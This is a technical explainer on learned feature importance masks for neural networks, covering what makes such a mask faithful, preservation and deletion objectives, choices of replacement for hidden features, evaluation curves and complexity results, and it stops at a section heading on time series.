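# Learning Feature Importance Masks That Are Faithful to a Neural Network

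## What a learned importance mask is and what it means for one to be faithful

A learned importance mask explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each part of the input a weight between 0 (hidden) and 1 (kept). An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the network, run on the partly hidden input, meets a goal set in advance, such as returning its original answer with as little of the input as possible. Such masks belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to establish why a trained system produced a given output. The technique began with image classifiers in 2017, and researchers now also apply it to text and to the internal components of language models.

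A mask can look convincing without reflecting what the network did, and establishing that it reflects what the network did is much harder than finding it convincing.

### Features, masks and replacements

The *explained model* is the network under study. Its weights normally stay fixed, since the explanation has to describe the network as it is. For an input x, f(x) is the score the model gives to the output being explained, such as the probability of the class "cow". The *features* are the units into which we divide x for the explanation, which may be pixels, patches, words or internal components. An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measure how important each feature was for this one prediction.

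A *mask* also has one number per feature, but it acts on the input. Where the mask is 1, the feature stays, and where it is 0, a *replacement* such as a black or blurred pixel takes its place. For feature i with value xᵢ, mask value zᵢ and replacement rᵢ, the model receives zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)rᵢ. A binary mask contains only zeros and ones, while a soft mask can also contain values in between. At 0.5, a pixel's colour is halfway between the original and the replacement.

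*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a popular image classifier, detected a cow. The paper's importance map traced the "cow" score to the one black sheep. A mask for this prediction would keep the black sheep's pixels and black out or blur the rest. The mask implies that the black sheep alone is enough for the model to predict "cow", which anyone can check by running the masked photograph through the model.

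For text, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) use the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. The features are words, and a special placeholder token replaces each hidden word. If the mask hides "great", the second sentence still reveals the sentiment, so a classifier may do just as well without the word even if it relied on it in the full review. Soft masks are also awkward for text. A dimmed pixel is still a pixel, but *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) points out that multiplying by a fraction need not give a valid input when the input is a sequence of discrete symbols.

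### Gradients, random masks and learned masks

Gradient-based attributions require the least computation. The gradient of f with respect to a feature measures how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all features. It can mislead when the model has saturated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the score by about 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the one feature responsible for the whole score looks irrelevant. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a reference input to the actual input and recovers the 0.993.

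Random-masking methods don't need access to the model's internals. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, draws many small random grids of zeros and ones and smoothly enlarges each to the size of the image to make a mask. It multiplies the image by each mask and records the class score. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that kept it.

Both families compute their numbers by a fixed rule, and the user then has to work out what the numbers mean. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, objected that most existing visualisations were heuristic, so that "their meaning remains unclear". They proposed stating a goal first, such as finding the smallest region whose hiding most reduces the class score, and then searching for the mask that meets it, so that the meaning of the mask is as clear as the goal.

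This clarity comes with drawbacks. The person making the mask has more choices to make, and the optimiser can improve its objective in ways nobody intended. Many learned masks also identify a set of important features without ranking them.

The choice of method matters in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

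### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

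Petsiuk and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a classifier labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road, but a human annotator has drawn a box around just the car. Comparing explanations with the box penalises an explanation that correctly includes the road. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore say that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-supplied answers.

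The distinction can matter legally. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A plausible but unfaithful reason could conceal discrimination.

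With human answers ruled out, there is usually nothing to compare an explanation with. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the models, which prevents anyone from knowing the correct explanation. Researchers can construct exceptions by planting a cue in the training data. For *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses, then fine-tuned an image classifier on the altered data. Its accuracy on sunglasses pictures with the circle rose to 100%, so a faithful explanation of those predictions should highlight the circle. Their explainer, trained on the original classifier, first highlighted generic features of the class and moved towards the circle over five refinement steps. However, Madsen and colleagues note that a model may behave very differently on inputs that contain a planted cue, so success on those inputs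 is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, and for particular models and inputs, rather than as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it is much simpler than the computation it describes, so almost any method will have a counterexample.

### Why there are several measures

For ordinary inputs, researchers measure different observable consequences that a faithful explanation should have. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's score when the selected features are removed, so a large drop is good. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only the selected features remain, so a small drop is good. *Infidelity* applies to numerical attributions and is the average squared gap between the score change that the attribution predicts for a perturbation and the actual change.

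Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which a different explanation scores best on each of these three measures. The model has four features and scores 20 when all are present. Hiding them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The selected features are the two with the highest attribution.

| Attribution of features 1 to 4 | Selected | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
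|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But this model's score comes from combinations of features, and features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1 out of 20, which makes the first attribution the worst of the three on sufficiency. It is also the worst on comprehensiveness, because features 3 and 4 still give a score of 6 when 1 and 2 are removed.

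Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to mean. A set of features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are sufficient for it, and one of these claims can be true when the other is false. Learned masks have an advantage because their objective already determines which claim is meant. But this also makes them harder to test, since a mask optimised for sufficiency will tend to score well on sufficiency whatever else is wrong with it.

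### Insertion and deletion curves

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how many features one selects. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided choosing a single cut-off by measuring the class score across the whole ranking. The *insertion curve* records the score as pixels are restored to a replacement image, from most to least important. The *deletion curve* records it as pixels are removed from the real image in the same order. The area under each curve is, in effect, the average score. A good ranking has a high insertion area and a low deletion area, because restoring the most important pixels should raise the score early and removing them should lower it early.

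For example, a model might have three features and compute its score by adding up the contributions of those present. Feature a contributes 0.6, b 0.3 and c 0.1.

| Ranking | Insertion values | Mean | Deletion values | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.17 |
| c, b, a | 0.1, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.50 |

The correct ranking scores better on both curves. Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number, which here would be 0.67 for the correct ranking and 0 for the reverse.

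In each row the two means add up to 1 because the model is a sum, so deleting a feature lowers the score by exactly as much as inserting it raises the score. This does not hold for networks in which features interact. For example, suppose a model scores 1 if at least one of two features is present. Inserting the features one at a time gives scores of 1 and 1, a mean of 1, while deleting them gives 1 and then 0, a mean of 0.5. No ranking can do better, so the mediocre deletion value reflects redundancy in the input, not a fault in the explanation.

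The curves also depend on how they are computed. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion starts close to the real input, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. Spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion and sharp maps on deletion. Scores also change with the replacement used. On one classifier, Møller and colleagues' learned masks scored 0.466 with zeros as the replacement and 0.261 with blur, while RISE scored 0.267 and 0.198. The methods stayed in the same order, but the gap between them shrank from about 0.20 to 0.06. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), the values also vary with the choice of images, preprocessing and number of steps, so comparing figures from different papers is unreliable.

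### Out-of-distribution inputs

All of these measures, and the masks themselves, depend on how the model responds to inputs with parts missing. Most networks cannot accept an input with a feature left out, so something must replace each hidden feature. The result tends to be an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one unlike those the model trained on. For example, few training photographs contain scattered black squares. Training puts little constraint on the model's output for such inputs, so the output may be meaningless.

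In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still clearly visible. The errors leaned consistently towards "healthy", so averaging over many masked scans would not cancel them. A drop in score after hiding a feature can therefore come from the lost evidence or from the strangeness of the altered input, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

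Replacements can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region restored onto a plain canvas may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. Blur avoids the sharp edges of such a region, but it only partly removes the feature because it leaves coarse shapes and colours.

For text, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats a mask token as a clean way to remove a word from a language model's input. But Sridhar and colleagues measured a bias in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions in which a placeholder string replaced words. Their string was arbitrary, and a token from the model's training data might cause less bias.

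Optimisation makes these problems more serious, because an optimiser searches the odd inputs for the one that scores best on its objective, whereas a random-masking method averages over many of them.

### The order of the steps

Someone building a mask has to make the following choices in roughly this order, since the earlier ones constrain the later ones.

1. Fix the output to explain and the units that count as features. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions over pixels, patches and words are not directly comparable.
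2. State the goal: a few features that preserve the output, or a few whose removal destroys it.
3. Choose the replacement, which gives "hidden" a definite meaning.
4. Make the mask trainable. Gradient-based search needs values that can change smoothly, whereas the finished explanation is often a binary mask or a ranking.
5. Decide whether to run the search afresh for every input or to train a *mask network*, a second network that outputs a mask for any input in one pass.
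6. Restrict the mask so that the optimiser cannot reach its goal through the model's erratic behaviour on strange inputs.
7. If the model is open to change, consider adapting it to partly hidden inputs, bearing in mind that the explanation will then describe the adapted model.
8. Test the finished mask, using at least one measure that played no part in its optimisation.

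## Deciding what the mask must achieve

Most learned masks are trained with one of two objectives. Under a *preservation objective*, the optimiser searches for a few features that keep the model's score high on their own. Under a *deletion objective*, it searches for a few features that make the score collapse when hidden. Both objectives penalise the number of features selected, because otherwise the optimiser could satisfy the first by keeping the whole input and the second by hiding all of it.

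Write x_z for the input x after masking with z. The objectives are then:

- Preservation: minimise λ Σzᵢ − f(x_z)
- Deletion: minimise λ Σ(1 − zᵢ) + f(x_z)

As before, f is the model's score. Σzᵢ is the total amount kept, and Σ(1 − zᵢ) the total amount hidden. The *size weight* λ is a positive number that sets the penalty for each feature. The explanation consists of the features that a preservation mask keeps or a deletion mask hides.

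The two objectives can give different explanations of the same prediction. Suppose one classifier gives a review a positive score of 1 if it contains "great" or "liked", and 0 otherwise. Another gives a negative score of 1 only if the review contains both "not" and "good". The table shows the value of each objective for a review that contains both words, with λ = 0.1. The optimiser picks the lowest value in each row.

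| Model | Objective | No words | One word | Both words | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word suffices | Preservation (words kept) | 0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | One word |
| Either word suffices | Deletion (words hidden) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | Both words |
| Model needs both words | Preservation (words kept) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | Both words |
| Model needs both words | Deletion (words hidden) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | One word |

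When either word suffices, preservation keeps only one, but deletion has to hide both. When the model needs both words, preservation has to keep both, but deletion can hide just one. Both objectives are valid, but a reader who takes a preservation mask for a full list of what mattered will miss "liked". *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) notes that its image masks show what was enough for the prediction and are not meant to recover everything that contributed.

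### Meaningful Perturbation and the size weight

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* introduced both objectives in 2017 as a "preservation game" and a "deletion game". Its experiments mostly used deletion. For each image, an optimiser took 300 gradient steps to find a small region that, when blurred, reduced the probability the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to the target class. This search recomputes the gradient as the mask changes, whereas a standard gradient map uses only the gradient at the original image.

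In one photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the "truck" probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from the learned mask sharply reduced it. Fong and Vedaldi also fitted boxes around the regions each method highlighted and looked for the smallest box that removed 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the score. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. This supports the claim that the masks find small, influential regions, although the test measures what the masks were optimised to do. In a more independent check on 5,000 images, using simplified versions of the masks, the scores fell quickly when constant colour or noise replaced the highlighted regions, even though the optimiser had only used blur.

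The masks did less well at pointing to the labelled object. On a set of about 20,000 photographs, their strongest point fell on the object 37.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best method and 27.9% for always choosing the centre. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected a high hit rate, because a deletion mask is meant to mark the smallest influential part of a picture, which may lie outside the object. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon reduced the network's score for that label more than blurring the jar. They suggested that the training pictures of chocolate sauce contained more spoons than jars.

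The size weight λ makes these masks harder to interpret. In the example above, keeping both "not" and "good" raises the score by 1 and adds a penalty of 2λ, so preservation keeps them only if λ is below 0.5. Keeping "great" also raises the score by 1 but adds a penalty of only λ, so preservation keeps it if λ is below 1. At λ = 0.7, the explanation for one prediction is "great" and the explanation for the other is empty. Nothing about the models justifies choosing 0.7 over 0.4, because λ weighs score against number of features, and these have no common unit.

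### Fixing the area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replaced the size cost with a fixed size. The user chooses a fraction a of the image, and the optimiser looks for the mask that gives the highest score among masks of that area:

maximise f(x_z) subject to Σzᵢ = a·n

where n is the number of pixels. They also restricted the search to smooth masks, so that only the score was left to optimise.

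Gradient descent cannot enforce the area directly, so the method uses a penalty. It sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with an ideal list of zeros followed by ones. With four features and a target area of a = 0.5, the ideal list is 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask with values 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 becomes 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 after sorting, and its squared differences from the ideal add up to 0.1. A mask of 0.5 everywhere has the same total area but a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore controls the mask's size and pushes its values towards 0 and 1. The penalty's weight only has to be large enough to enforce the constraint, so its exact value has little effect on the mask.

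To explain a prediction, Fong and colleagues learned separate masks for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. They reported the smallest area at which the masked image scored at least as high as the original. This still requires choosing a threshold, but the original score is easier to interpret than a penalty per pixel.

They call such a mask *extremal* because every smaller mask should fall short of the threshold. If so, one mask gives us information about all the smaller ones. But this holds only if the optimiser found the best mask at each size. Testing six areas also gives only a rough estimate of the smallest area that reaches the threshold.

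Varying the mask's area also shows how evidence accumulates. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the chosen size. But part of an image can score higher than the whole, as the best 15% of a porcupine photograph did. The preservation objective rewards masks that exceed the original image's score, even though they are supposed to explain that score.

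### Combining preservation and deletion

A mask can also be required to pass both tests, so that the kept features produce a high score and the rest produce a low one. Fong and colleagues describe a hybrid objective that maximises f(x_z) − f(x_{1−z}), where x_{1−z} is the input with the kept and hidden features swapped.

In the two-word example, with the same size penalty of 0.1 per word, the hybrid keeps both words whichever model is being explained. This fixes the omission of "liked", but the mask no longer shows whether the words are substitutes or work only together. Running the two objectives separately would show this.

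*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023) added compactness to the requirements of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Its method, MaRC, favours small masks made up of connected passages.

The mask should be compact because a reader needs the neighbouring words to interpret a word. For example, "good" means something different after "not". MaRC encourages compactness by letting each word's weight raise or lower the mask values of nearby words. The optimiser learns how far this influence extends, and an extra term favours a wide reach while still allowing sharp boundaries. A separate penalty grows with the square of the average mask value.

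They tested MaRC on film reviews with BERT, a language model from 2018 that they trained to classify sentiment. For each review, they kept or removed the top 5% of words, then 10%, and so on up to 95%, and averaged the change in the model's score. They also measured how often the highlighted passages overlapped substantially with passages marked by people. The table includes versions of MaRC that leave out one part of the objective, and two other methods. Occlusion hides stretches of text and records the drop in score. Shapley sampling adds words in random orders and averages the change each word makes.

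| Method | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Overlap with human passages (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.028 | 0.518 | 0.163 |
| Without the term for the remaining words | 0.052 | 0.304 | 0.123 |
| Without the size cost | 0.120 | 0.266 | 0.046 |
| Without the wide-reach term | 0.036 | 0.535 | 0.091 |
| Occlusion | 0.022 | 0.415 | 0.125 |
| Shapley sampling | −0.015 | 0.728 | 0.079 |

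Removing the term for the remaining words cut comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304, so sufficiency alone left out evidence that the model could use. Removing the wide-reach term raised comprehensiveness slightly but cut overlap with human passages by almost half, so the term's main benefit was plausibility. Shapley sampling beat MaRC on both measures of faithfulness, even though MaRC directly optimises versions of them. However, the explanations from Shapley sampling looked much less like the human ones.

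On 500 ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-101, MaRC had a sufficiency of 0.196, compared with 0.260 for Meaningful Perturbation. Their comprehensiveness was almost equal, at 0.612 and 0.605, and integrated gradients did better than both, at 0.641. MaRC was also slow, taking about a minute to explain an image and two to three minutes to explain a review.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the trade-off between the requirements explicit by giving the sufficiency error a weight α and the necessity error a weight 1 − α. The necessity error is the distance between the output with the selected features hidden and the output with all features hidden. If the weighted total is ε, the sufficiency error is at most ε/α and the necessity error at most ε/(1 − α). With equal weights and a total of 0.05, neither error can exceed 0.1. The paper also proves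 that, if adding features never spoils either property, some set satisfies both and is smaller than the sufficient and necessary sets put together.

A weighted sum still lets a good result on one requirement offset a poor one on the other. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains predictions about time series, instead uses the probability that the selected stretches both preserve the prediction and change it when removed.

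### Which output to preserve or destroy

The score f also has to be chosen. A classifier first computes an unbounded number for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so each class's probability depends on every class's logit. Suppose a model has only two classes, "cat" and "dog", and gives both a logit of 3 for a photograph that shows a cat and a dog. The probability of "cat" is 0.5. If a mask hides the dog and the "dog" logit falls to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.95, although the "cat" logit has not changed.

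A preservation mask for the probability therefore scores better when it hides evidence for rival classes. In Brinner and Zarrieß's example, a photograph of an animal, MaRC kept only the head and tail when the target was the softmax probability. Those parts distinguished the animal from similar classes. When the target was based mostly on the class's own logit, MaRC highlighted all the parts that indicated the class. The probability is a suitable target for explaining why the network chose this class over another, and the logit for showing what counts as evidence for the class.

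The logit also has a drawback, because a mask can lower it substantially without changing the predicted class if the other classes' logits fall too. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used the probability and Fong and colleagues (2019) used the logit, so the two papers' scores and mask sizes are not directly comparable, even on the same images.

The target can also be inside the network. Fong and colleagues allow f to be the activation of an internal unit. The mask then explains why that unit responded rather than why the model chose a class. Preserving a whole internal representation is stricter than preserving the output, because different internal states can lead to the same output.

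A mask can also be applied to a network's internal components, with the class score still as the target. Fong and colleagues did this for a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern. For one image, 25 channels were enough to match the original class score.

### The rate-distortion formulation

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) treats an explanation as a form of lossy compression. Just as a compressed image uses fewer bits but introduces some error, the explanation keeps fewer features but allows some change in the model's score.

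Let S be a set of features to keep, and let y be an input that agrees with x on S and has random values elsewhere. The *distortion* of S is

D(S) = E[½(f(x) − f(y))²]

where E is the average over the random values. The *rate* is the number of features in S. For an allowed distortion ε, the goal is the smallest S with D(S) ≤ ε.

Because the difference is squared, a score above the original counts against the set as much as one equally far below it, so the porcupine's overshoot would no longer be rewarded. The distortion is also high for a set whose score matches the original on average but varies widely with the random values.

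For real networks, Macdonald and colleagues replaced the set with a soft mask and minimised D(z) + λΣzᵢ by gradient descent, which again requires a size weight, λ. They set λ to 0.5 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for colour photographs, after tuning it on a single image from each dataset. A later version, described in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), fixes the number of features instead, much as extremal perturbations fix the mask's area.

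They compared the method with seven others on 50 images per dataset, starting from a random image and restoring features in order of importance. On digits, their ranking reduced the distortion fastest. On photographs, it was also fastest for the first few features, but other methods reached lower distortions later. They had expected this because the penalty on mask size favours masks that select few features.

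### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) asked in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* whether any efficient method could solve this problem exactly. They studied models whose inputs and output are 0 or 1, which neural networks can represent. A set of features is relevant at level δ if fixing them and randomising the others preserves the output with probability at least δ.

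The problem is hard partly because d features form 2^d possible sets, or about 10³⁰ for 100 features. Checking a single set exactly can also be hard, because it requires counting over all the values of the hidden features. Together these put the problem in a class called NP^PP, which computer scientists believe is much harder than the familiar NP problems.

Sampling makes checking a set much easier. About 220 random inputs are enough to tell a set that meets the level δ from one that misses it by at least 0.1, with at most a one-in-three chance of error, and more samples reduce that chance. Finding a small set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1. For d = 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. Keeping every feature already guarantees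 a factor of d, so the theorem rules out any substantially better guarantee.

The proof resembles a large version of the either/both example. It turns a logical formula into a model that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if many extra features all equal 1. If some combination of values makes the formula true, a small set of features is enough to preserve the output; otherwise, a sufficient set must contain nearly all the extra features. An algorithm that found a set close to the smallest possible size could therefore be used to determine whether the formula can be true, a problem known to be hard.

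Learned masks often use one fixed replacement instead of random values, which removes the counting problem. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that even then, finding the smallest set is NP-complete, including for ordinary networks with continuous inputs. Approximating its size within nearly the same factor is also NP-hard.

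These are worst-case results. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that people regularly solve NP-hard optimisation problems in practice, and the theorems do not show that gradient descent fails on a typical photograph. But they do mean that gradient descent has no general guarantee of finding a good mask. It stops at a *stationary point*, where no small change to the mask improves the objective, and a much better mask may exist elsewhere.

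For example, suppose the model that needs both words gives a soft mask the score z₁z₂, and let λ = 0.1. If the search starts with both mask values at 0.05, hiding more of either word improves the objective, so the search ends with an empty mask and an objective of 0. If both values start at 0.2, the search ends by keeping both words, with an objective of −0.8. The starting mask is therefore part of the method. Macdonald and colleagues started at 0.2 everywhere, and Fong and colleagues started with the whole image visible.

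Removing features one at a time is an unreliable alternative. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that, for single predictions, keeping more features can make the output less likely to stay the same. For example, a model might output 1 only when two features are equal. If both are 1 in the input and hidden features are replaced with 0, hiding either one alone changes the output, so a step-by-step search keeps both. But hiding both preserves the output, because the two replacements are equal.

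Checking that a learned mask is sufficient for a given replacement takes a single run of the model, but showing that no smaller mask would suffice is much harder. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), for example, describes Batched Gradient SIS, which uses gradients to remove pixels in batches. The remaining pixels are guaranteed to keep the model's confidence above a chosen threshold, but there may be more of them than a slower search would leave. The size of a learned mask is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much of the input the model needs.

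### Several small sets for one prediction

Even for a perfect optimiser, several masks may be equally good. When "great" and "liked" are each sufficient alone, two masks tie, and the choice between them depends on the starting point or on rounding. Many more masks can tie. For example, a model that outputs 1 when at least 10 of 20 features are present has 184,756 smallest sufficient sets for an input that contains all 20.

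Sufficient sets can also differ in size. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes the smallest sufficient set from a *subset-minimal* one, which stops being sufficient if any of its features is removed. If a model needs either feature 1 or both features 2 and 3, then {2, 3} is subset-minimal but {1} is smaller. A search that only drops features cannot get from {2, 3} to {1}.

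*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a text example in which "tastes good" and "tastes refreshing" are both minimal sufficient sets for the same prediction. Many methods return only one of them. A method that searches for several sets without shared words would still miss the second, because both contain "tastes". The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, gives "good" and "refreshing" equal importance. It also gives each word 0.5 in both of the two-word models above, so it does not distinguish substitutes from words that are needed together. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues that sufficient sets and Shapley values are different kinds of correct explanation, and that they can disagree even for trivial models.

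Tied explanations are not always equally faithful. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* also describes a review in which "amazing" occurs twice. Either occurrence alone preserves the prediction, but the second played no part in the model's decision on the full review. A mask that keeps only the first has the same size and score as one that keeps only the second, so a preservation objective does not favor the first.

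## Choosing what replaces the hidden features

Hiding a feature means replacing it with something else, so a mask's explanation of a prediction depends on the replacement. Suppose a detector for black cats gives a region the score 1 − b, where b is the region's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A cat with a brightness of 0.1 scores 0.9. Covering it with white lowers the score to 0, and grey lowers it to 0.5, but black raises it to 1. If the replacement is black, a preservation mask can hide the whole cat without lowering the score, and no deletion mask can lower the score.

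The replacement itself can also change the prediction. For example, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a classifier's prediction to "healthy". A preservation mask would have to keep those parts to preserve the original prediction.

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) define a mask much as the rate-distortion framework does, but state explicitly that it depends on the distribution Q of replacements. They argue that an unsuitable Q leads to larger masks, because hiding even a few features then disturbs the output. Their method fixes Q and retrains the model to tolerate it. Choosing the Q that gives the smallest masks would be risky. Black, for example, gives the smallest mask for the cat because it hides nothing.

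Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the heatmap.

### Constant values, blur and noise

The simplest replacement is a constant, such as zero or the average colour of the training images. It takes little computation and contains no information about the particular input. But it doesn't hide a feature whose value is already close to the constant, and in images it creates flat patches with sharp edges.

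Blurring the hidden features avoids sharp edges but leaves the coarse content. A clear sky looks much the same after blurring, so a mask based on blur cannot reveal that the model relied on the sky's colour.

Random colours also remove the coarse content, but the result looks even less like a photograph. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, hid randomly chosen pixels in 1,000 photographs and filled the gaps using several methods. Random gaps should not remove the evidence for the class, so a good replacement should keep the class's probability high. The average colour, blur and random colours all did much worse than two generative models.

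The replacement also affects which errors appear in the masks. When Chang and colleagues ran Meaningful Perturbation with blur, the masks contained stray patches and pixels. With random colours, they contained stray lines outside the object.

### Content from a generative model

Chang and colleagues proposed replacing hidden regions with plausible content, which a generative model produces from the visible pixels. The objective uses the classifier's average score over such fills. Their method, FIDO, learns a probability of keeping each pixel. At every step it draws a batch of binary masks, fills the gaps and adjusts the probabilities. Processing one image took about a minute.

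They compared six replacements using the same search procedure and the preservation objective. The strongest generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN) that fills gaps with texture consistent with the surroundings. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the mask failed to match a human-drawn box. For the crop score, they enlarged the contents of the mask's box to full size and ran the classifier on the result. A low score means a small box gave a high class probability.

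| Replacement | Localisation error (low is good) | Crop score (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Average training colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN had the best crop score but the worst localisation error. As with Meaningful Perturbation, a poor match with human boxes does not make the masks wrong. For example, the mask for a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, included part of the net around it. The crop score is more useful here because it involves no replacement, so it does not favour masks trained with a particular replacement.

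The main drawback is that what the generator has learned becomes part of the explanation. Suppose feature 2 always equals feature 1 in the training data, but the classifier uses only feature 1. A mask can keep feature 2 alone, and a good generator will restore feature 1 from it. The output stays the same, so the mask marks as important a feature that the classifier ignores. If hidden features were set to zero instead, this mask would fail. Sarpong and Commey note that filling in hidden features based on the visible ones and filling them in independently give the same expected output only when the features are independent, which pixels are not.

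Generators may also have their own biases, as Bhalla and colleagues warn. If a generator was trained mostly on images of camels on sand, it may fill in sand under every camel. A mask could then leave out the sand even though the classifier depends on it.

Chang and colleagues expected their method to improve with better generators. Image generators have improved a lot since 2018, which should make the filled images more realistic. But a better generator is also better at restoring the evidence that the mask hid, so realism alone does not solve this problem.

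### Noise inside the network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, moved the replacement from the image to an internal layer of the classifier. Their method, information bottleneck attribution, changes each activation R in that layer to

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where λ is the mask value and ε is random noise with the activation's usual mean and variance. A fully hidden activation therefore still has a typical size, which a black pixel may not. However, the noise is independent for each activation, so the combination of activations can still be unusual.

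This replacement also gives importance a unit. The more noise an activation contains, the less information it can pass on. If R lies t standard deviations from its mean, the method assigns it

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²t² − 1]

units of information, which dividing by ln 2 converts to bits. At λ = 0, this is zero. At λ = 0.5, an activation equal to its mean gets 0.46 bits, and one two standard deviations away gets 1.18 bits. The optimiser minimises the classification error plus β times the total information, so β has the same role as the size weight λ in the previous section.

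The total is an upper limit on the information that gets through, so Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that regions with zero bits are not necessary for the prediction. They add that the network may still use such a region when there is no noise. For example, if a photograph shows several objects of the same class, the mask may discard some of them. The guarantee applies to activations rather than pixels. Each activation depends on a patch of the image, so enlarging the map to the size of the image gives only approximate boundaries.

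They tested the masks by replacing image tiles with a constant value, a replacement the search had not used. Across two classifiers and two tile sizes, the masks beat the other methods in three of the four settings and came a close second in the fourth.

### Fixed and learned replacements for time series

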